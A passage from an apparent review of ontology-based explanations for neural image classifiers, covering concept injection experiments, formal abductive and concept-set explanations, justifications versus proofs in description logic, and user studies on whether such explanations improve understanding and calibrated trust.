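Even agreement on every possible image would not determine how the network works internally. Someone could rebuild the wagon network around a single neuron that is 0 for long freight trains and 1 for all others, and have it output type B when that neuron is 0. A person who wants to know which properties of a train matter can ignore this internal difference, but the difference between wagons and smoke matters to anyone who plans to use the network on new images.

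### Plausible accounts

In their 2021 paper, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite called their derivations "plausible and understandable justifications for how [the networks] might have achieved their results", and compared them to the way people rationalise a choice after making it.

The comparison to rationalisation is apt, though it offers little reassurance. A person who rationalises may happen to name the true reason, but nothing about the process makes this likely. Others can examine the reason given, but that does not help a developer who needs to know whether the network will still work when the locomotives have no smoke.

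The same paper sometimes goes further than this caution allows. It says that the network classified image i₁ as type B "because" it was identified as both a long train and a freight train. The word "because" implies that the output depended on both concepts, which the 2021 experiments do not directly test.

### Concept injection

Such a test has to change what the network represents and observe the output. Because a network can misread an edited image, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite change the activations instead in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*. They call this injecting a concept, and it works as follows:

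1. Collect images with and without the concept, usually 200 of each, and record the activations of every neuron.
2. Score how well each neuron separates the two groups.
3. Select the neurons whose score is above a threshold.
4. For each selected neuron, compute its median activation on images with the concept and its median on images without it.
5. Run a new image through the network, but overwrite the selected neurons with one of these two sets of medians. The rest of the network then computes an output from the altered activations.

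Using the medians for images with the concept injects the concept. Using the others injects its negation.

The score that worked best is

r = 1 − ∫ min(f₊(a), f₋(a)) da,

where f₊ and f₋ are the estimated distributions of the neuron's activation a on images with and without the concept. If the distributions do not overlap, r is 1. If they are identical, r is 0.

The main test used a network that recognises type A trains. For four concepts relevant to type A, the 20 best neurons had average scores between 0.87 and 0.96. For open roofs and long wagons, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite classify as irrelevant, the averages were below 0.25. MixedTrain, also classed as irrelevant, reached 0.67, probably because mixed trains always have a passenger car, which the network represents.

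The theory then predicts what each injection should do. Take a train with a passenger car, a freight wagon and no reinforced car. It is not of type A. Adding a reinforced car would make it a war train, so injecting that concept should change the output to type A. There are four kinds of test:

- S₁: injecting the concept should leave the output unchanged.
- S₂: injecting the concept should change the output.
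- S₃: injecting the negation should leave the output unchanged.
- S₄: injecting the negation should change the output.

These are the percentages of test images on which the output agreed with the prediction:

| Concept | Neurons overwritten | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | S₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmptyTrain | 14 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
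| WarTrain | 11 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Traffic sign: black symbol | 148 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| Traffic sign: black band | 43 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 94.7 |

The last two rows come from a network that sorts photographs of German traffic signs into four classes, such as "road closed" and "end of all restrictions". Adding a black band to a "road closed" sign, for example, should turn it into an "end of all restrictions" sign.

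These results answer much of the objection for the networks in question. Injecting the absence of freight would change the wagon network's output for i₁ but not the smoke network's. The type A network behaved like the wagon network. Its output depended on a few of its about two million neurons, and those few also separate images with a concept from images without it.

The way the threshold was set makes the percentages look somewhat better than they are. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite lowered it step by step and kept the value at which the outputs best matched the theory's predictions on validation images. The neurons used to confirm the theory were therefore chosen partly because they agreed with it. The bias is probably modest, since the threshold only determines how many neurons are taken from the top of a ranked list.

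Some of the tests are also easy to pass. All war trains are of type A, so injecting WarTrain should make the output type A, whatever it was before. Neurons that stood for "type A" rather than for war trains would also pass this test. The S₃ test is harder for such neurons, because injecting the absence of a war train should leave an empty train classified as type A.

Injection can also help to explain mistakes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite selected type A trains that the network had missed and in which a mapping network had failed to detect a reinforced car. Injecting the concept corrected the output in 96.1% of these cases. For undetected passenger cars, the figure was 98.7%.

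A third experiment tested MobileNetV2, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, on images of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed. The classifier's top label was correct for 70% of the images, which fell to 36% when de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the dogs' faces. Injecting the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons raised it to 64%.

The ridgeback experiment provides weaker evidence than the train results. All the examples of the concept show Rhodesian ridgebacks, so the selected neurons may represent the breed rather than the face. Injecting the concept into pictures of other dogs with visible faces would help distinguish the two, but the experiment covered only ridgebacks. It also had no theory to predict when the output should stay the same.

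### A relation learned in one direction

The results for passenger cars were the weakest among the trains, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite investigated why. An empty train has no passenger car. In the theory, this can take two forms:

- EmptyTrain ⊑ ¬∃has.PassengerCar: empty trains have no passenger car.
- ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ ¬EmptyTrain: trains with a passenger car are not empty.

The two statements are contrapositives of each other. They are true in exactly the interpretations where no train fits both descriptions, so any theory that entails one entails the other.

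De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested whether the type A network had learned two rules, that empty trains have no passenger cars and that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. They injected one concept and used a mapping network to detect the other. When they injected EmptyTrain into 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, the mapping network stopped detecting a passenger car in 95.6% of them. When they injected the passenger-car concept into 1,000 images of empty trains, the mapping network for EmptyTrain changed its answer in only 2%. They conclude that the network had learned the first rule but not the second.

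The justification for i₃, the train with a single empty wagon, derives EmptyTrain partly from the absence of passenger cars. The derivation is sound, but it includes a step that the network apparently did not take. If the absence of a passenger car had led the network to represent the train as empty, injecting a passenger car should have removed EmptyTrain far more often than 2% of the time.

The 95.6% is harder to interpret. Empty trains never have passenger cars in the training images, so a mapping network for passenger cars can learn to treat signs of an empty train as evidence that there are no passenger cars. If its inputs include the overwritten neurons, the injection changes its answer directly, without any inference by the main network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report no control for this, such as a mapping network that receives only activations computed after the overwritten neurons.

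If both results hold up, no ordinary theory can describe how this network relates the two concepts. A theory with the axiom would predict an effect in both directions, and one without it would predict none. Describing the relation would require something like directed rules, in which setting one concept changes another but not the reverse.

### What interventions leave open

An injection can produce a combination of activations that no image would cause, because the medians are computed for each neuron separately. Suppose one neuron responds to a passenger car at the front of a train, another responds to a passenger car at the back, and most trains in the sample have both. Injection then activates both neurons, even in an image of a train with only one wagon. The network never learned how to handle such a combination, so its output may reveal little about how it processes normal images.

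One remedy is to change the activations as little as possible. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the original activations z and the desired concept values c′, and look for new activations z′ that minimise

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

Here q is a probe that predicts the concepts, L measures how far its predictions are from c′, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. But activations close to natural ones can still be unnatural, and the search may find changes that alter the probe's predictions without meaningfully affecting the rest of the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tried a probe-based method, which produced the predicted output for about 89% to 92% of the images, compared with up to 98% for the medians.

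A single neuron can also contribute to several concepts. If a neuron responds to both passenger cars and reinforced cars, overwriting it to inject one concept also alters the other, and the experimenter may attribute the effect to the wrong concept. Mapping networks for the other concepts can detect such side effects but may miss some.

A further problem is that the best direction for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for changing it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish a decoding direction, which serves to read a concept from the activations, from an encoding direction, along which the activations move when the concept becomes stronger. A small example shows why the two can differ. Let α be the strength of a concept and β something unrelated, such as the brightness of the background.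 Two neurons have the activations

a₁ = α + β and a₂ = β.

The difference a₁ − a₂ equals α, so the decoding direction is (1, −1). When the concept becomes stronger, only a₁ rises, so the encoding direction is (1, 0).

Suppose the output depends only on a₂, and therefore only on the background. The concept then has no influence on the output, even though the decoding direction reveals it perfectly. Moving the activations along the decoding direction lowers a₂ and so changes the output, which would wrongly suggest that the concept matters. Moving them along the encoding direction correctly leaves the output unchanged. Doumanoglou and colleagues also check whether a direction affects the output more than random directions do. Concept injection could use a similar control, with random sets of neurons.

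Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can give a wrong answer even when their internal states contain the information they need. Huang and Wang (2026) studied this gap between detection and use in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. They could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning by altering the models' internal representations of concepts, so the models used these concepts. In a model whose training they followed, concepts could be read from its internal states early, but the model only later learned to reliably select the ones a question required.

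An output can also have more than one sufficient cause. The train in i₄ is of type B both as a passenger train and as a long freight train. Injecting the absence of a passenger train should therefore leave the output unchanged, but this would not show that the network ignores passenger trains. The theory's more informative prediction is that the output should change if one injects the absence of PassengerTrain together with that of LongTrain or FreightTrain. A hitting-set tree finds these pairs as the minimal removals among the concept facts for i₄. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected only one concept at a time, so their experiments did not test such predictions.

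### Explanations entailed by the network itself

Another approach keeps the logic but replaces the theory of trains with a logical description of the network. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, introduced it. Let I be the set of statements x₁ = v₁, …, xₙ = vₙ that give the value of each input feature, such as the brightness of each pixel. Let N be an exact encoding of the network and of the range that each feature can take, and let φ state the class that the network outputs. An explanation is a set X ⊆ I such that

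- X ∪ N ⊨ φ;
- X′ ∪ N ⊭ φ for every proper subset X′ of X.

This is a justification whose fixed theory is the network. It therefore guarantees that the network outputs the same class as long as the features in X keep their values, whatever values the other features take within their ranges.

The encoding is possible because a common type of neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A 0-or-1 variable indicates which case applies, and the rest is linear arithmetic. To test whether X ∪ N entails φ, a solver searches for input values that agree with X but give a different class, and the entailment holds if there are none.

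Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. It computes

- a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0);
- a score of a + b for class 1 and a − b for class 2.

For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the output is class 1. The output is class 1 whenever b is positive, that is, when x₁ is greater than x₂. Fixing x₁ at 0.7 guarantees this, since x₂ is at most 0.5, so the explanation can leave out x₂. It must include x₁, because if x₁ could vary, it might be 0.1, and the scores would tie. The only explanation is therefore {x₁ = 0.7}.

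An explanation of this kind would distinguish the wagon network from the smoke network if it covered the whole network, from the pixels to the output. For the smoke network, it would fix enough pixels to guarantee that s stays above 0.5. It would not distinguish the wagon network from the rebuilt version with a single neuron, because whether φ follows depends only on which output each input produces. The explanation therefore shows what the output depends on, but not the steps the network takes to compute it.

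Finding a minimal explanation takes a lot of computation. The deletion algorithm needs one test per feature, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes these tests as NP-complete. To avoid repeating them on a large network, it first explains a smaller one, built so that every set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then restores detail until the explanation is minimal for the original too. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is harder still, because the number of tests can grow exponentially, according to Ignatiev and colleagues.

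Gomes and colleagues use interval arithmetic to avoid some calls to the solver. In the example, fixing x₁ at 0.7 puts the score for class 1 between 1.1 and 1.7 and the score for class 2 between 0.4 and 1.0. The intervals don't overlap, so the program can drop x₂ without calling the solver. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this cut the average time per explanation from almost eight minutes to about two. The network in this test had only six layers of eight neurons. For some smaller networks, the extra calculations took more time than they saved.

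Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, divide the range of a feature into parts and simplify the network separately for each. This saved up to about 40% of the time for deeper networks, but again often made small ones slower. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, so the tests need much less computation. According to the paper, the tests do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

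*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by weakening the guarantee. It allows the pixels outside the explanation to change only slightly, by at most 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. It also uses approximate bounds to discard many pixels at once, which requires care because two pixels that are each irrelevant alone can change the class together. For a convolutional network that recognises digits, the minimal explanations contained 114 pixels on average and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the best earlier method. *FAME* also presents the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, but does not prove that they are minimal for the network itself.

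The method considers only small changes to the image, so if none of them can alter the class, the minimal explanation is the empty set. When the network's output is robust to all of these changes, the explanation therefore contains nothing about why the image belongs to the class.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to be any formula about the inputs that guarantees the class, rather than only a list of fixed features. The formula can therefore express relations such as "x₁ is greater than x₂". In Gomes and colleagues' example, that formula covers every input that receives class 1, while {x₁ = 0.7} covers only those where x₁ is 0.7. To save time, the program can search only the inputs that turn chosen internal neurons on or off just as the given image does. This made it possible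 to explain deep networks that earlier methods of this kind could not handle, but the formulas are large and complex, and people need visualisations to understand them.

None of these explanations mentions wagons. Even if a list of 114 pixels provably determines the output, a reader may have no idea what the pixels have in common.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, seek a similar guarantee for concepts. They split a network into an encoder, which converts an image into activations, and a head, which computes the class from them. They then erase concepts from the activations and check whether the class changes.

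Let C be the list of available concepts and z the activations for one image. For any set R of concepts, let z_R be the activations after erasing every concept that is not in R. A set X ⊆ C is sufficient for the class k if

head(z_R) = k for every R with X ⊆ R ⊆ C.

An explanation is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. Canizales and colleagues also compute minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the class. They can use hitting sets to find both kinds of set, because the two are related in the same way as justifications and minimal removals.

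With 300 concepts and a set X of two, there are 2²⁹⁸ choices of R to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it outputs k for some set of retained concepts, restoring another concept never changes the output. They then only need to erase every concept outside X and run the head once. They report experiments that support the assumption for their models.

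A network that followed the train theory would violate it. Suppose a mixed train, which is of type C, has an empty wagon, a freight wagon, a passenger car and a long wagon. Erasing the passenger car and the long wagon makes it a rural train, also of type C, because it then has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon (the freight wagon) and no long wagon. The quick check would therefore accept the empty wagon and the freight wagon as sufficient. But restoring only the long wagon makes the train neither rural nor mixed, so the network should no longer output type C. Any class whose definition requires the absence of something can cause this problem.

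The method maps the network's activations into the space that CLIP uses to represent both images and text, and obtains a direction for each concept from captions that mention it, so it needs no concept labels. Canizales and colleagues applied it to five classifiers of everyday objects or satellite images, with 150 to 300 concepts each. For pictures of ships, {harbour} alone was sometimes sufficient. An image often had hundreds of minimal sets, but for each group of images in the main tests, such as correctly classified cars, at most five sets covered every image under at least one erasure method.

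Some of the sets are strange. One for ships consists of boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and "fairy" was sufficient for many satellite images of cropland. The classifiers may rely on irrelevant features, but the translation into CLIP's space could also produce such sets, as Canizales and colleagues suggest for the classifier with the least plausible results.

Erasure has the same weaknesses as injection. Ideally, it would set one concept to zero and leave all others unchanged, but it can alter them too. One of the three erasure methods rebuilds the activations from a short list of concepts. For one type of network, this often changed the predicted class before any concept was erased, so Canizales and colleagues had to exclude the method for those networks.

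The resulting guarantee is much narrower than the one for pixels. It covers edited versions of a single image's activations, whereas Papi's theoretical proposal covers every input to which the explanation provably applies. The guarantee also depends on the erasure method and on monotonicity.

Even the narrower guarantee would be a useful check on a justification. With LongTrain and FreightTrain as the available concepts, the minimal sufficient set for i₁ in the wagon network contains both, which matches the justification. In the smoke network, erasing both concepts leaves the output unchanged, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. The empty set shows that the output depends on something else, even if nobody has thought of smoke.

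## What people understand from a justification

Even a justification that describes the network correctly is of little use to someone who can't see how the output follows from it. A justification gives the premises and leaves the reasoning to the reader. For the type B train in image i₁, the missing reasoning has two steps:

1. LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁) and the definition of LongFreightTrain yield LongFreightTrain(i₁).
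2. LongFreightTrain(i₁) and the definition of TypeB yield TypeB(i₁).

Adding these steps turns the justification into a proof with six statements: the four premises, the intermediate result and the conclusion. Most readers could probably find the intermediate result without help. The justification that starts from the wagons is harder because it has six premises, and readers must work out that the train is long and that it is a freight train before they can take the two steps above. With those two results included, the proof has ten statements.

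Ontology editors usually show justifications, which only pinpoint the axioms responsible for a conclusion. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that displays proofs instead, because they also show how the conclusion follows from those axioms.

### A mistake that is easier to find in a proof

Borgwardt, in *Concise Justifications Versus Detailed Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, gives an example in which the difference matters. An ontology about cows entails that grass is an animal, and the justification consists of four axioms:

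- Cow ⊑ Mammal: cows are mammals.
- Mammal ⊑ Animal: mammals are animals.
- Cow ≡ ∀eats.Grass: cows are exactly the things that eat nothing but grass.
- ∃eats.⊤ ⊑ Animal: anything that eats something is an animal.

A reader may stare at this list for some time without seeing why grass should be an animal. The proof goes as follows:

1. Whatever eats nothing but grass is a cow, and therefore an animal.
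2. Something that eats nothing at all also eats nothing but grass, so it is an animal.
3. Anything that eats something is an animal too.
4. So everything is an animal, including grass.

The absurdity appears in the second step and can be traced to the definition of a cow. Replacing ≡ with ⊑ in that definition would repair the ontology.

The train theory avoids the same problem by defining an empty train as one with at least one empty wagon and no wagons of any other kind. Without the requirement for an empty wagon, a locomotive on its own would count as an empty train, and so as type A.

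### How hard justifications are to follow

Horridge, Bail, Parsia and Sattler developed a score for the difficulty of a justification and tested it in experiments with OWL users, using justifications from existing ontologies. The score is a weighted sum of features, including the number of different logical symbols, the number of axiom types, and whether the axioms have a hidden consequence such as "everything is an animal". According to Borgwardt, several user studies supported the score by relating it to the number of errors people made when working with the justifications.

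By these criteria, the type B justification for i₁ should be fairly easy to understand, because it uses only ⊓ and ⊔ and both of its axioms are equivalences. The justification for the single empty wagon in i₃ has seven members and also uses ¬, ∃ and ∀. But the participants already knew OWL, so we can learn little from their results about a doctor or a train driver who has never seen these symbols. Those readers would need the justification in words, and the wording could affect how easy it is to understand.

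Borgwardt used the score to compare justifications with proofs. The cow justification has 4 statements and a score of 400. Its proof has 9 statements, and its steps, each scored as a small justification, have an average score of 236 and a maximum of 380. Borgwardt repeated the comparison for 1,573 types of justification, which represent more than two million justifications from published ontologies. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the proofs were about twice as long as the justifications, and the average step was about half as complex. However, the hardest step was usually about as complex as the whole justification, so someone who gets stuck on a justification may also get stuck on one step of its proof.

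These are calculated scores, and no participants read the proofs. The ontologies used a lightweight logic that lacks ⊔, and the definition of type B needs ⊔. Equivalences caused most of the unusually long proofs. In one case, a justification with two axioms became a proof with twelve statements in one program and five in another. Equivalences are common in the train theory, so the choice of program could affect proof length there too.

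*The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) points out that the right measure of a proof depends on how someone reads it. An ontology engineer who doesn't know the ontology may have to inspect the entire proof, so its total size matters. Other measures include the complexity of single steps and "bushiness", which is 1 for a linear proof and higher for one with many branches.

In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics compared different proofs of the same conclusion. One kind, the elimination proof, removes one term at a time. For i₁, it would first remove LongFreightTrain from the two definitions, which gives

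TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ (LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain),

and then apply the two facts. In one comparison, some participants saw no difference between the two proofs, and most of these said that both took the same effort to understand. In the last two tasks, participants found a detailed proof and a proof optimised for size easier than the alternatives, because these proofs were shorter, with simpler axioms and steps. Ten experts are too few to settle which form is best, and they compared proofs only with other proofs, so the study doesn't show that proofs are easier than justifications.

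*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. A proof twice as long as its justification therefore has to save readers enough effort at each step to make up for its length.

### Clarity is only one benefit

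An explanation can help its reader in at least four ways, and each needs a different test:

- The reader finds the text clear. An experimenter can simply ask.
- The reader can predict the network's output for a new image.
- The reader notices when an output is wrong.
- The reader trusts the network to the right degree, accepting most of its correct outputs and few of its wrong ones.

The last two are related, but someone who can spot errors when told to look for them may still accept every output in daily use.

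Experiments support only the claim that minimal-entailment explanations of neural networks are clear, and most of this evidence is indirect because it comes from people who read justifications for ontologies. No experiment appears to have tested whether these explanations help people predict outputs, notice errors or adjust their trust. In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on ontologies in explainable AI and similarly concluded that ontologies could well improve users' understanding, but that the empirical evidence is still limited.

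Agafonov and Ponomarev expect ontology-based explanations to suit domain experts, who already know the concepts and the logical connections between them. In 2024 they studied how users see such explanations, but users' views can't establish the other three benefits.

Ratings of related explanations are mostly favourable. *LLEXICORP* (2025) presents a system that describes the concepts behind an image classifier's output and combines the descriptions into a short text. In its survey, 75% of participants found the texts helpful for understanding the prediction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared visual explanations with and without text written by a language model. Adding the text significantly increased people's sense that they understood the AI and their trust in it, and the gain in felt understanding partly explained the gain in trust. However, people who feel they understand a system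 may not actually understand it.

### Reading an explanation accurately

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, measured what people could do with an explanation and what they thought of it. The explanations were decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of questions to an output. The program Trepan fits such a tree to a neural network's outputs, choosing at each point the question that best separates the classes.

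Their extension, Trepan Reloaded, favours questions about general concepts. It multiplies the usual score of a feature X by

log |sub(X)| / log |sub(T)|,

where |sub(X)| is the number of concepts that X covers in the ontology and |sub(T)| is the total number of concepts. In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" covers two, so its score shrinks to about 27% of its original value. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a score of zero and can't appear in the tree.

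The 63 participants worked with trees for either loan decisions or heart disease. They did three main tasks, with these average results:

| Task | Measure | Without ontology | With ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Seconds | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement about what affects the decision | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Seconds | 28 | 21 |
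| Find an action that would change the decision | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Seconds | 117 | 58 |

Participants also rated the trees built with an ontology as easier to understand. These trees matched the networks' outputs almost as often as ordinary trees did, at 92.6% versus 92.8% for loans and 88.2% versus 89.3% for heart disease.

This is good evidence that an ontology can make an explanation easier to use, although the participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had doctorates. It is weaker evidence that the explanation helps people understand the network, because participants had the tree in front of them and the correct answer was whatever followed from it. An ontology can also leave out factors the network uses. For example, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so its trees could not include them even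 if the network relied on them.

The preference for general concepts may not carry over to the trains. A general concept in the loan ontology, such as gender, is familiar from everyday life, but the general concepts in the train theory include "war train" and "rural train". Newcomers don't know what these terms mean, though they can count a train's wagons.

### Predicting the output

A rule that gives the conditions for a decision is closer to a justification than a decision tree is. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested such rules in *Evaluating XAI*, using a system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. The participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. In a typical rule, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees.

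In the first experiment, 45 people saw 18 situations with the system's advice. One group also received rules, another received similar past cases, and a third received no explanation. All three groups then had to predict the advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that decided it. The group with rules was significantly better at naming the decisive factor, but no group was significantly better at predicting the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, so people could guess the advice without an explanation.

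The group given rules also felt they understood the system better than the group given no explanations. Across participants, though, this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007) and no significant correlation with naming the right factor (r = 0.19). With 45 people, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship, but these results are a reason not to treat ratings of clarity as a sign of understanding.

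A similar experiment with the train networks would need images on which the network and the theory disagree, such as an empty train with smoke for a network that relies on smoke. Otherwise, anyone who has learned the definition of type B could easily predict the output of a network that is right 99% of the time, even without knowing anything about the network.

Such an experiment could also test whether shorter justifications are better. A laconic justification for i₁ would leave passenger trains out of the definition of TypeB. But a reader who sees the full definition learns another way for a train to be of type B, which could help with the next image.

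### Trust in a wrong output

People want explanations to make them both more willing to act on a system's advice and better at recognising when it is wrong. These aims conflict whenever the advice is wrong. A false justification can look just like a true one, as with i₆, where NN_B misclassifies a train with two short freight wagons as type B and the mapping network for LongTrain makes a corresponding error. The derivation might then persuade someone to act on the output when they would otherwise have hesitated.

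No experiment has measured this risk for minimal-entailment explanations, so the evidence comes from experiments on simpler rules. In the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, another 45 people received advice that was wrong a third of the time. During 18 practice rounds, they learned after each decision whether it had been correct. In the next 30 rounds, participants who saw rules or past cases followed the advice more often than those without explanations, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions.

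The result for rules is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one participant who had followed the advice in a third of the rounds. Past cases had a clearer effect. The rules in this experiment were the ones the system actually used, mistakes included, so a careful reader could in principle have learned where they failed. A reader may not be able to learn this about a neural network from a justification of its output, because the justification need not describe what the network did.

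More recent evidence suggests that rules may make little difference. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including rules. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand, often because the reasoning behind them was missing. A proof would not necessarily satisfy the second group, since it shows how a conclusion follows from the rules but not why anyone should accept them.

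Cau and Spano also summarise an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when it gave examples than when it gave deductive, rule-based explanations. Deductive explanations may therefore be less persuasive than examples.

The confidence stated with an explanation may matter more than the explanation itself. In the loan experiment, high stated confidence multiplied the odds that people would follow the AI by about 3.4. RevelioNN similarly attaches a "degree of belief" to each justification. A value such as 0.9996 looks very reassuring, but it depends on mapping networks whose probabilities may be badly calibrated.

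With trains, unlike loans and insulin, a reader can check the facts. Anyone who reads that i₆ shows a long train can look at the picture and see two short wagons. Justifications plausibly help people notice errors when the concepts are this visible and the reader takes the time to look. In medicine, a concept fact about a scan may be as hard to verify as the diagnosis.

### Checking outputs against the theory

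A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe the network's computation. For example, a program can use justifications to check whether an output fits the rules of the domain, given the concepts in the image. It can then send a person every output that has no justification.

The 2021 test on trains allows a rough estimate of how well this would work. Suppose NN_B labels 1,000 images as type B, and 10 of these labels are wrong. If none of the 10 has a justification, the program flags them all. But about 30 of the 990 correct labels would also lack a justification, at the 3.0% rate de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found for NN_B. Only about a quarter of the flagged images would be errors. For NN_C, where the rate was 0.4%, about 10 of the 14 flagged images would be errors.

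Even the result for NN_B would be useful, since a person could find all the errors by looking at 40 images instead of 1,000. But this optimistically assumes that every wrong label lacks a justification. If half of the wrong labels received a false justification, the check would miss five errors, and only one flagged image in seven would be an error. The 2021 test included no images of other types, so the true figure is unknown.

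People can also use justifications to improve the theory. They have long helped people find wrong axioms in ontologies. But a missing axiom leaves no derivation to inspect, so someone has to collect the outputs without justifications and look for what they have in common.

The theory about wagons that DL-Learner found for type B would be a good candidate, because it leaves out trains with just two short passenger cars. A person who sees several such images together, all correctly labelled but without a justification, could soon suggest the axiom

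(≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ TypeB.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite propose this use but report no experiment in which people found missing axioms this way. Anyone who adds an axiom should also check what else now follows from the theory. If a new conclusion is absurd, a justification will narrow the search for the error to a few axioms, and a proof may show which of them is wrong.
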